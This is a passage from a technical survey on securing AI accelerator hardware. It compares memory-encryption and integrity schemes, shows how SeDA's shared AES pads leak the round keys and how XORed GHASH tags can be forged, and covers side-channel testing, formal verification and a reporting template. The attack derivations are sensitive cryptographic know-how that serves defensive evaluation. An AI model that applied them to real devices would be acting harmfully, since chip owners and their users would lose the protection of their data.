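Much of the traditional overhead came from metadata. Intel's memory encryption for general-purpose processors stores a 56-bit version number for each 64-byte block, which adds 11% to storage and bandwidth. MACs and the tree that protects the version numbers add further overhead.

MgX computes the version numbers on the chip from a few counters, so it needs no tree. As long as each write to an address uses a new number and each read uses the latest one, the usual security arguments for counter mode and the MAC apply unchanged. Hua and colleagues simulated four image classifiers on an accelerator for reconfigurable chips. Average traffic for inference rose by 0.8%, compared with 29% under the conventional scheme.

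GuardNN uses the same idea with an untrusted host. In simulation, encryption and MACs together added 2.4% to the traffic, compared with 35.3% for the conventional scheme. On the real reconfigurable chip, encryption without MACs lowered throughput by at most 3.1%, and Hua and colleagues expected a fourth AES engine to reduce this to 1.9%. TNPU, a 2022 design, also has no tree and generates its version numbers in an on-chip cache.

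The remaining MAC traffic depends on how the blocks line up with the tiles, because a chip can't check part of a block without fetching all of it. In an example from Lee and colleagues, one layer writes its output as three tall tiles and the next layer reads it as four squares. If each written tile has one MAC, fetching the first square means fetching two whole tiles, which doubles the traffic. SecureLoop searches for block sizes and schedules that avoid this, and ran networks up to 33.2% faster than a scheduler that ignored encryption. It doesn't change the cipher or the MAC, so the security level stays the same.

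SeDA and its successor also XOR all of a layer's MACs into one. Traffic rose by 0.12% on a simulated server chip with 20 GB/s of memory bandwidth and by 0.03% on a simulated phone chip with 10 GB/s, and the slowdown was below 1%. Seculor, the scheduling framework in the November 2026 paper by Xuan and colleagues, divides data at the boundaries of both layers' tiles and reduces metadata traffic by 91.2% compared with earlier secure schedulers.

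Overhead is not always near zero, though. On Seculor's largest simulated array, which used the slower parallel AES design, the latency overhead was 1.61 times for AlexNet and 1.69 times for ResNet-18, compared with 7.76 and 9.99 times for the tile-based method. Dividing data at tile boundaries also helps little in fully connected layers, which have no overlapping tiles.

### One AES output, several pads

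SeDA also saves hardware in the AES engines. A 64-byte block normally takes four AES calls, one for each 16-byte segment. SeDA makes one call, with result X, and forms the pads X ⊕ k₁, X ⊕ k₂ and so on. The kᵢ are the round keys, which AES derives from its main key and uses in sequence. They are the same for every block.

In the successor paper, Xuan and colleagues argue that a pseudorandom value XORed with any fixed unknown value is still pseudorandom. This is true of each pad on its own, but counter mode needs pads that look random together. For two segments m₁ and m₂ of the same block, the stored data satisfy

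c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂ ⊕ (k₁ ⊕ k₂).

X cancels, along with the address and version number that went into it, and k₁ ⊕ k₂ never changes. An attacker can therefore win the game of telling two weight sets apart by submitting one set that is all zeros and another with a single non-zero segment, then checking whether c₁ ⊕ c₂ is the same in every block. The attacker's advantage is 1, which means zero bits of security.

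The published SeDA algorithm has a worse problem, because k₁ ⊕ k₂ reveals the main key. An attacker can obtain this value from one block with known contents, such as part of an image they submitted. They can also guess it as the most frequent value of c₁ ⊕ c₂, since ReLU leaves many zeros in stored results. In AES-128, each round key consists of four 32-bit words. If one round key is (a₀, a₁, a₂, a₃), the next is (b₀, b₁, b₂, b₃), with

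b₀ = a₀ ⊕ g(a₃), b₁ = a₁ ⊕ b₀, b₂ = a₂ ⊕ b₁, b₃ = a₃ ⊕ b₂,

where g is a public, reversible function. The XOR of the two round keys is therefore (g(a₃), b₀, b₁, b₂). The attacker reads off b₀, b₁ and b₂, reverses g to get a₃, and computes b₃. The calculation of round keys also runs backwards, so a single round key gives the main key and with it every pad.

The successor XORs X with combinations of round keys. By the paper's count, AES-128 has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such combinations. This blocks the direct calculation, but if the chip always uses the same selection of combinations, the differences between pads don't change and the attacker still wins the game. If the chip uses enough combinations to reveal ten independent differences, the attacker can list all 1,024. The list includes the round keys, so the attacker can test each entry as a possible round key. Noise drawn from a short list fails for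 a similar reason.

Making a separate AES call for each segment would fix both designs, but it would also bring back the AES engines they removed. At the bandwidths in the SeDA simulations, one pipelined engine at 1 GHz is fast enough for the phone chip, and two are enough for the server chip. Sharing an AES output across segments therefore saves at most one engine, or 78,800 gates.

### XORing the tags

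The saving in MAC traffic doesn't depend on these pads, so an owner could keep it and use ordinary counter mode. Whether the saving weakens security depends on which MAC the chip uses. The Seculor paper argues that forging the XOR of many tags is as hard as breaking the MAC itself. This holds if every tag behaves like the output of a random function of the data, address and version number, but a MAC can be secure without having that property.

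GHASH, the polynomial hash in AES-GCM, is an example. It is linear, so XORing a pattern d into a chunk of data changes its tag by d·Hʲ, where H is the secret key and j depends on the position. If the attacker XORs the same d into the same position of two equally long chunks, the changes to the combined tag cancel:

d·Hʲ ⊕ d·Hʲ = 0.

The chip accepts the change under any key, as it would with a plain row sum. Seculor's hardware budget includes a GHASH unit, but its security argument assumes a collision-resistant keyed hash. If the chunk tags come directly from the GHASH unit, the combined tag gives zero bits of security against such pairs.

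The repair takes little hardware. The chip can include the address and version number in the hash and encrypt each chunk's result with AES before the XOR. AES-GCM already makes one AES call per tag to produce a pad, so the number of calls stays the same, although the chip can no longer make this call in advance. The repair should preserve most of the reduction in traffic.

### The defences side by side

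In the table, "proved bound" includes proofs that assume a sound cipher, and "best known attack" includes attacks calculated from a published design. "Unknown" means there is neither a proof nor a successful attack. The overheads come from different chips and networks.

| Asset and attacker | Defence | Reported or calculated overhead | Security level | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, tampering | RADAR | 1.83% more time | at most 1 bit | best known attack |
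| Weights, tampering | HASHTAG | 257 bytes per hashed layer | 0 bits in unhashed layers | best known attack |
| Weights, tampering | Polynomial hash, 128-bit tags on the chip | 336 bytes, 60 microjoules per check | about 111 bits | proved bound |
| Weights, tampering | Parity under the Craft cipher, with each block of 64 weights encrypted one bit position at a time | 5.9% more area for the related fault detector | 64 bits per block of 64 weights (8 bits if each cipher block held eight whole weights), 0 for replays | proved bound |
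| Off-chip data, reading and tampering | MgX | 0.8% more traffic | 64-bit MAC, AES encryption | proved bound |
| Off-chip data, reading | SeDA's shared AES output | one engine and XOR gates | 0 bits | best known attack |
| Weights, theft | ArrowCloak | 0.2% of the protected multiplications | broken in 11.5 seconds for BERT | best known attack |
| Weights, theft | SEAL | less than full encryption | not established | unknown |
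| Architecture, bus | NeurObfuscator | 37% more time on average | layer error rate of 0.31 | best known attack |
| Architecture, bus | SparseLock | 32% less speed than compression alone | not established | unknown |
| Architecture, bus | Four fixed schedules | padding, depends on the network | at most 2 bits leaked | proved bound |
| Weights, power | BlackJack, 64 weights | 2.46% more area | about 6,400 traces | best known attack |
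| Weights, power | ShuffleV | 13.7% more time | resisted one attack with a million inputs | unknown |
| Intermediate values, power | ModuloNET | 3 times the look-up tables | secure against one probe, part by part | proved bound |

Strong protection against tampering now adds so little overhead that using a weak checksum instead saves less than 1% of memory traffic and a modest amount of logic. Masking, which protects against power measurement, still takes several times the resources of an unprotected design, and its security proofs cover only a limited attacker. The overhead figures for shuffling also need careful comparison, because BlackJack's 2.46% is for a small processor, whereas Lee and colleagues put the overhead of several protected accelerators, one of which relies on shuffling, at around twice the area and power or more.

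### The case for cheap defences

Standard encryption burdens tiny devices the most. *In-Situ Encryption of Single-Transistor Nonvolatile Memories without Density Loss* (2025) argues that a separate AES engine takes significant time, area and energy in such devices. The serial engine has only 3,000 gates but is slow and uses a lot of energy per byte. On a 24 MHz processor, it handles about 1.1 MB/s, just enough for a network with 100 KB of weights that runs ten times a second. It would draw about 48 microwatts, which may be more than a sensor running on harvested energy can spare. A lightweight cipher such as Craft may fit in some devices where AES doesn't, though others have no room for either cipher.

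Chips that compute inside the memory array can't use the usual baseline, because the weights must stay usable where they are stored. Some of these memories also keep their contents when the power is off, which gives a thief time to read the weights. The survey by Lee and colleagues describes two stronger options. One XORs the weights with a secret as large as the model and undoes the effect through the inputs, but it needs a cipher to generate the secret. The other splits the weights into two shares, which doubles the computation. If neither fits, the realistic alternative to flipping columns is to store the weights in plain form.

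Non-cryptographic checks protect as well as a MAC does against random faults, such as bit flips caused by stray particles, because no attacker chooses which bits flip. A parity bit needs no key, and error-correcting codes can repair errors that a MAC can only detect.

An attacker who has a device for only an hour can't collect three days' worth of traces, and a thief who wants a quick copy may give up on permuted weights if no public model resembles them. A designer who relies on attackers having little time can make that claim testable by stating how long the attacker has access and how fast they can measure.

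Low-cost defences can also be added to hardware already in use. Adding an encryption engine requires a new chip, but software can add checksums or change how a network's layers appear to an attacker. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives an order-of-magnitude estimate that encrypting all of an NVIDIA H100's memory traffic in software on the GPU would take about 11% of the chip's computing power. The keys would still need a safe route to the chip.

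A lightweight defence can also be added around a core that has been proved secure. Error correction beneath a MAC repairs random faults before they stop the chip, and shuffling can multiply the effect of masking. The core's security bound still holds as long as the extra layer uses separate secrets and gives the attacker no new signal. SeDA's pads break the first condition because they expose the cipher's round keys. RADAR could break the second by zeroing groups of weights, since the network's outputs then depend on whether a check passed.

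### When the saving is real

The proof of the stronger scheme usually shows whether a version with less overhead is also less secure. MgX removes stored version numbers, but the proof only requires that version numbers never repeat and that the attacker can't alter them, and on-chip counters meet both conditions. SecureLoop changes the order of work and the size of the blocks, neither of which the proof restricts. Both schemes therefore achieve their savings without losing security. The saving from a parity bit is also valid, provided that the bit is claimed to protect only against random faults.

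SeDA removes AES calls, but the security proof for counter mode requires a separate call for every pad. HASHTAG leaves some layers unhashed, so its bound doesn't apply to them. RADAR replaces large secret multipliers with signs, which reduces the security level to one bit. In each case the hardware does less work because it provides less protection, and the overhead figure doesn't reflect that reduction in protection.

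Many permutation and traffic-disguise schemes have no stronger version with similar overhead to use as a starting point for comparing savings at equal security. An owner can instead compare the hardware saving with the value of what the best known attack recovers, but has to repeat the comparison whenever a better attack appears.

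## From a proof on paper to a guarantee for a chip

A bound for one defence does not yet cover the whole chip. The chip combines several defences and needs a source of keys, and both its circuit and its silicon may differ from the model in the proof.

### Three sound arguments that don't add up

An accelerator might store its weights in a secret order, give each weight a parity bit, and multiply in a fresh random order in each run. Its designers might argue that someone reading the memory doesn't know where each weight belongs, that the parity bits catch any single flipped bit, and that shuffling 64 weights raises the number of traces a power attack needs from about 100 to 6,400. Even if each argument is correct on its own, the chip's response to a failed parity check can undo the other two defences.

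Suppose the chip responds to a flipped bit in a weight by pausing to fetch a clean copy, and then carries on. The pause is visible in the power trace just before the chip multiplies by that weight, so an attacker who flips one stored bit can locate the same multiplication in every run, and about 100 traces are again enough. The pause also exposes the secret order. The attacker has already read the weight's value from memory, and only has to test which of the 64 inputs, multiplied by that value, fits the measured power. Repeating this with the other weights reveals the rest of the order.

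Stopping with an error message can also leak data. A remote Rowhammer attacker normally can't read the victim's memory, but many weak cells flip in only one direction, say from 1 to 0. If hammering such a cell triggers the error, the cell held a 1; if not, it probably held a 0. With 0.05% of cells vulnerable, the attacker could read about 46,000 of ResNet-18's 93 million bits, and others once the model moves to different pages. Statistical ineffective fault attacks use the same idea against ciphers, and Azouaoui (2021), in *Shortcut Side-Channel Security Evaluations*, combined these attacks with power measurement.

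Replacing a weight with zero can reveal its value. In the last layer, zeroing a weight w lowers a score by w·x, where x is the input that w multiplies. An attacker who knows that x is 3 and sees the score fall by 255 can work out that w was 85. Encrypting the weights in counter mode wouldn't prevent this, because the cipher's security proof covers only attackers who read data without changing it. RADAR can expose its sign key in a similar way when it zeroes groups of weights.

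The arguments fail in combination because each one assumes a different attacker, and a real attacker can read, flip and measure. The bounds do add up if each defence has its own independent secret and each bound holds for an attacker who also sees everything the other defences do. Then

Pr[any defence fails] ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃.

The simplest way to extend the guarantee to a chip is to make the chip's visible behaviour independent of its secrets. If a MAC covers encrypted weights, an alarm reveals at most one bit of ciphertext, which is useless without the key. The chip should also check the whole layer in a fixed order before the shuffled multiplications begin, and stop after the same delay whichever weight has changed.

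### Keys, counters and random numbers

A secret has no more possible values than the random seed it comes from. *Side-Channel Countermeasures’ Dissection and the Limits of Closed Source Security Evaluations* (Bronchain and Standaert, 2020) examines a protected AES program that the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI published for a small ARM processor. The program shuffles 16 operations, which have about 2⁴⁴ possible orders, but it generates the order from a 16-bit seed, so at most 65,536 can occur. For another step it uses a 2-bit seed, which leaves four possible orders.

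If every chip of the same design contains the same key, an attacker who extracts it from one chip can attack them all. Each chip therefore needs its own root key, from which it can derive separate keys for encryption, authentication and shuffling. Using one secret for two purposes is dangerous. In SeDA, for example, the pads exposed the cipher's round keys.

Version numbers can run out. If a chip writes to the same address 1,000 times a second, a 32-bit version number returns to zero after 50 days and the pads start to repeat. A 56-bit number would last two million years. A power failure that resets the counter also makes the pads repeat. For intermediate results, the chip can avoid this by drawing a new key whenever it starts. Weights have to survive a restart, so their version number needs on-chip memory that keeps its contents without power. Otherwise an attacker can restore an old model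 along with its old tags, which would still be valid.

Even with unique counters, a key can safely encrypt only a limited amount of data. AES never produces the same output for two different counter values, whereas truly random pads would occasionally repeat. After q blocks of 16 bytes, this difference gives an attacker an advantage of up to about q²/2¹²⁹. To keep 32 bits of security, an owner can encrypt at most about 400 trillion blocks under one key. An accelerator that writes 1 TB of results per second reaches this limit in under two hours, and one that writes 10 GB per second reaches it in about a week. Changing the key is easy here because the next run overwrites the intermediate results.

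### Checking the circuit

A circuit satisfies non-interference if changing a secret never changes anything that an observer can see. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SLED-IFV*, describe the standard way of proving this for a hardware description, the code from which software generates the circuit:

1. The verifier makes two copies of the circuit.
2. Both copies receive the same public inputs but may hold different secrets.
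3. A solver searches for any sequence of steps after which the visible signals differ.

If the solver proves that no such sequence exists, the visible signals don't depend on the secret. If it finds one, the designer has an example of the leak.

In an accelerator, the weights might be the secret and the memory addresses might be the visible signals. Suppose each address depends only on a loop counter that goes up by one every clock cycle. The counters in the two copies start equal, and if they are equal before a cycle, they are equal after it. The addresses therefore match in every run, whatever the weights are. But suppose the chip saves time by skipping weights that are zero. When only one copy has a zero weight, that copy moves on one cycle early, the counters differ, and the solver reports a leak.

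The same check can find flaws that arise when defences are combined. Suppose the shuffling order is the secret, the attacker controls the memory contents, and the pause after a failed parity check is visible. The two copies will then pause at different times. The network's answers also depend on the weights, so the designer has to list those answers as permitted leakage. The method covers only digital signals, and it can't bound the chance of forging a checksum or the amount of information in a power trace.

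Published examples come mostly from processors and ciphers. The benchmark in *SecIC3* (2026) contains ten open designs of arithmetic units, memory modules and processor cores. All ten run in constant time only if their inputs meet certain constraints, so a security claim has to state those constraints. The nine cases in SLED-IFV include masked cipher components, a floating-point divider and small processors, but neither collection contains a neural accelerator.

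Accelerators should be good candidates for such a proof, since most follow a fixed schedule. Their multipliers are hard for a solver to analyse, but the proof may not need them. Dai and colleagues replace a complicated block with a simpler one, after proving that the simpler block allows everything the original can do. If the addresses don't depend on the products, a block that may output any number can replace each multiplier.

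### What AI has done to the cost of proofs

Verification takes more than half the effort in hardware projects, and critical bugs still reach first silicon in over 85% of them, according to a Stanford presentation that cites 2024 figures from Siemens. Proofs that take less effort would therefore make a large difference.

In SLED-IFV, a language model suggests how to break a proof into easier parts, and a conventional solver accepts or rejects each part. The solver ran up to 603 times faster and completed two proofs it had previously failed to finish in 12 hours. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't make the solver certify a leaky circuit. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) treats this division of labour as essential, because a plausible argument from a language model is not a proof.

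In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor*, Lee and Kang (2026) designed a processor and wrote its specification, and AI agents then wrote most of the machine-checked proof that the two agree. The theorem covers the correctness of results, not secrecy, and it leaves out the caches. For AI chips, *Toward a Formally Correct Simulator, Assembler, and Verifier* describes about 200,000 lines in the proof language Lean that model Amazon's Trainium accelerator. This project also aims at correctness, in particular when translating programs.

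In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) estimates that people would need 132,800 hours to formalise a 166-page proof that OpenAI verified in Lean in 17 hours. This compares people's working hours with computer time, so the saving in money may be smaller.

AI has made proofs easier to write, and the two rescued proofs in SLED-IFV show that this extends to hardware security. Deciding what to prove still takes experts. Green (2026), in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, warns that the value of a Lean proof depends heavily on how the theorem is worded. For example, a proof checker would accept HASHTAG's count of one matching value in 256 but wouldn't check its assumption about the attacker.

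### Measuring the silicon

No theorem can establish how noisy a chip is or whether its shares influence each other. Testers usually describe noise by the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance in average power due to the data, divided by the variance of the noise. If power rises by one unit for each 1 bit in a random byte, the data contribute a variance of 2. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 units, its variance is 100 and the ratio is 2/100.

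This figure also depends on the tester's equipment. The number of traces an attacker needs against d shares grows roughly as σ²ᵈ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If a better antenna halves σ, the attacker needs about a quarter as many traces on an unmasked chip, a sixteenth as many with two shares and a sixty-fourth as many with three. A security claim for a masked chip should therefore state the assumed noise level and leave a generous margin for attackers with better equipment.

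Independence of shares is measurable too. For a secret bit with shares s₁ and s₂, the tester fits the measured power to

P = α + β·s₁ + γ·s₂ + δ·s₁·s₂.

If the shares don't interact, δ is zero. Otherwise, the average power is α + (β + γ + δ)/2 when the secret is 0 (the shares are equal) and α + (β + γ)/2 when the secret is 1 (they differ). An attacker can find this difference of δ/2 by comparing averages, even though the masking proof rules out such a leak. A tester who knows the random shares can estimate δ directly and report an upper limit for it, which is more useful than reporting that a test found nothing.

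### Opening the design to attackers

ANSSI's AES program combines masking with shuffling. It disguises each byte x as

(r_m ⊗ x) ⊕ r_a,

where ⊗ is multiplication in a field with 256 elements, and r_m and r_a are random masks. A preliminary test by its designers found no dependence on the data in 100,000 measurements. Bronchain and Standaert recovered the full key with fewer than 2,000.

Bronchain and Standaert attacked the protections one at a time. The program uses the same r_m for all 16 bytes and computes a look-up table from it before each encryption. They recovered r_m completely through a statistical analysis of the traces. They then looked for operations with little or no shuffling and combined many points of each trace using models trained beforehand. Finally, a computer tried the most likely keys. In theory, each countermeasure multiplies the attacker's work, but they kept each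 factor close to one. They attribute the result to the low noise of an ordinary commercial chip, not to a design error.

Bronchain and Standaert, who had the source code, argue that some of their steps would have been hard to automate without it, even with machine learning, so evaluators without the code could easily have overestimated the chip's security. Certification schemes make this worse by rewarding secrecy. They count an attack as more difficult if it needs confidential design information, so publishing a design can lower its rating. The rating is then a poor measure of security against an attacker who obtains the design later.

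Azouaoui points out that a device can pass a leakage test and withstand every attack tried on it without being certifiably secure, because a better attack may exist. Azouaoui therefore favours starting from the strongest attacker, who has the source code and can choose the inputs, keys and random numbers while studying the device. Evaluators then remove any of these powers that are unrealistic and state how much harder the attack becomes.

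For an accelerator, this means giving evaluators the design files and a sample chip on which they can set the weights, the sign key and the shuffling order. Few designers release even the design files. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Analysis of Accelerator TEE Designs*, surveyed 51 ways of extending a TEE to an accelerator and found source code for only 12. If evaluators with full access fail to break a chip, that is much stronger evidence of its security than a failed attack in a closed test, though someone may still find a better method of analysis.

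### Attacks outside the model

A proof gives no guarantee against an attacker it excludes. In autumn 2025, researchers published Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, three attacks on the encrypted memory of server processors. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. Intel and AMD had excluded such physical attacks from their threat models, yet the Battering RAM board cost only about $50.

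The attacks worked without breaking AES. The processors encrypted memory without a version number for each write, so the same data at the same address always produced the same ciphertext. WireTap and TEE.fail used these repetitions to recover the secret keys that a machine uses to prove to customers that it is genuine. Battering RAM redirected memory requests so that the processor accepted old ciphertext. Manufacturers had left out version numbers because storing and protecting them for a large memory takes too many resources. MgX shows that an accelerator can compute version numbers instead of storing them. Combined with MgX's MACs, they would prevent both repeated ciphertext and the replay of old ciphertext.

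Wang, Huang and colleagues found that many of the 51 accelerator designs have no memory encryption at all, so they can't resist a physical attacker.

### What rests on an assumption

AES has no proof of security either, but it has more evidence behind it than most low-cost defences. Its security is a conjecture that thousands of researchers have failed to refute in 25 years of attacks on one fixed, public design. Most of the low-cost defences have faced only a few attacks, chosen by their own designers.

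Recent work with AI adds to that evidence. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack, found almost entirely by a language model, on AES-128 reduced to 7 of its 10 rounds. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, but it needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen blocks, which would take about 20 trillion years to encrypt at 1 TB/s. The full cipher remains unbroken. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) expects established ciphers to hold because they lack the mathematical structure that an attacker could exploit.

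Less-studied ciphers call for more caution. For the lightweight cipher LEA, the same model cut an attack on 13 of its 24 rounds from 2⁸⁶ steps to under an hour on a desktop computer. The attack doesn't affect full LEA or Craft, but it suggests that a small cipher needs a wide safety margin. The result also matters for home-made disguises, because each of Anthropic's two main results cost only about $100,000 in computing.

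In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". They don't name an algorithm and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, and call for a faster move to those standards. NIST (2026) also remains confident in them. The post-quantum standards replace public-key methods, which people use to agree on keys and sign software, so the advice suggests a weakness in those methods and not in AES.

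Later reporting supports this reading. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, relays a New York Times report that the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography, a public-key method. The ciphers and MACs that protect an accelerator's memory therefore appear unaffected. The chip may still rely on elliptic curves to receive a key from an owner or to check the signature on new firmware. An attacker who recorded the key exchange could later decrypt everything protected by that key.

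Anthropic has separate results on lattice problems, the family that includes LWE. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote the company as saying that these results have no practical consequences today but lower its "long-term confidence in structured lattices". A designer who bases a low-rank mask on LWE should therefore state whether the mask uses a structured version of LWE.

Some defences need no such assumption. A one-time pad is one, but for ResNet-18 it would need 11.7 MB of secret storage on the chip. A polynomial hash with on-chip tags is another, and it takes 352 bytes for the same network, including the key. A small chip therefore has room for unconditional protection against tampering with its weights, but it will normally need a cipher to hide them.

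### A reporting template

The whole claim for a new defence can fit on one page. The right-hand column below fills in the template for a polynomial hash over ResNet-18's weights, with 128-bit tags on the chip. Its gaps are deliberate, because readers also need to know which steps are missing.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asset and goal | What the defence protects and what counts as a successful attack | Weights in off-chip memory; the chip accepts a changed weight |
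| Attacker | Knowledge, access, number of attempts or traces | Knows the design and all weights but not the key; up to 2²⁰ attempts |
| Exclusions | Attacks and assets that the claim doesn't cover | Theft of weights, power measurement, faults inside the chip |
| Security level | A bound for every attacker in the class, or the best known attack, labelled as such | At most about 2⁻⁹¹ over all attempts, proved |
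| Mathematical assumptions | Each cipher or hard problem, and how much scrutiny it has had | None |
| Physical assumptions | Each one with its measured value, method and confidence | Key stays secret and tags stay unaltered on the chip; not yet tested |
| Keys and randomness | Source, true number of random bits, storage, lifetime | 128 random bits per chip; new key and tags with each model |
| Response to a failed check | What the chip does and what an observer sees | Withholds the answer; same delay for every change |
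| Combination | Other defences, shared secrets, signals that pass between them | Alarm can reveal single bits to a Rowhammer attacker unless the weights are encrypted |
| Circuit | Version checked, property proved, input constraints, parts left out | Not yet checked |
| Open evaluation | Who attacked, with what information and effort, and the best result | Not yet done |
| Overhead | Figures at this security level, beside a standard design at the same level | 352 bytes; 60 microjoules and about 6 ms per full check with one hash unit at 1 GHz, calculated; standard design not yet measured |
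| Public material | Design files, code, traces and proofs | Hash and proof |
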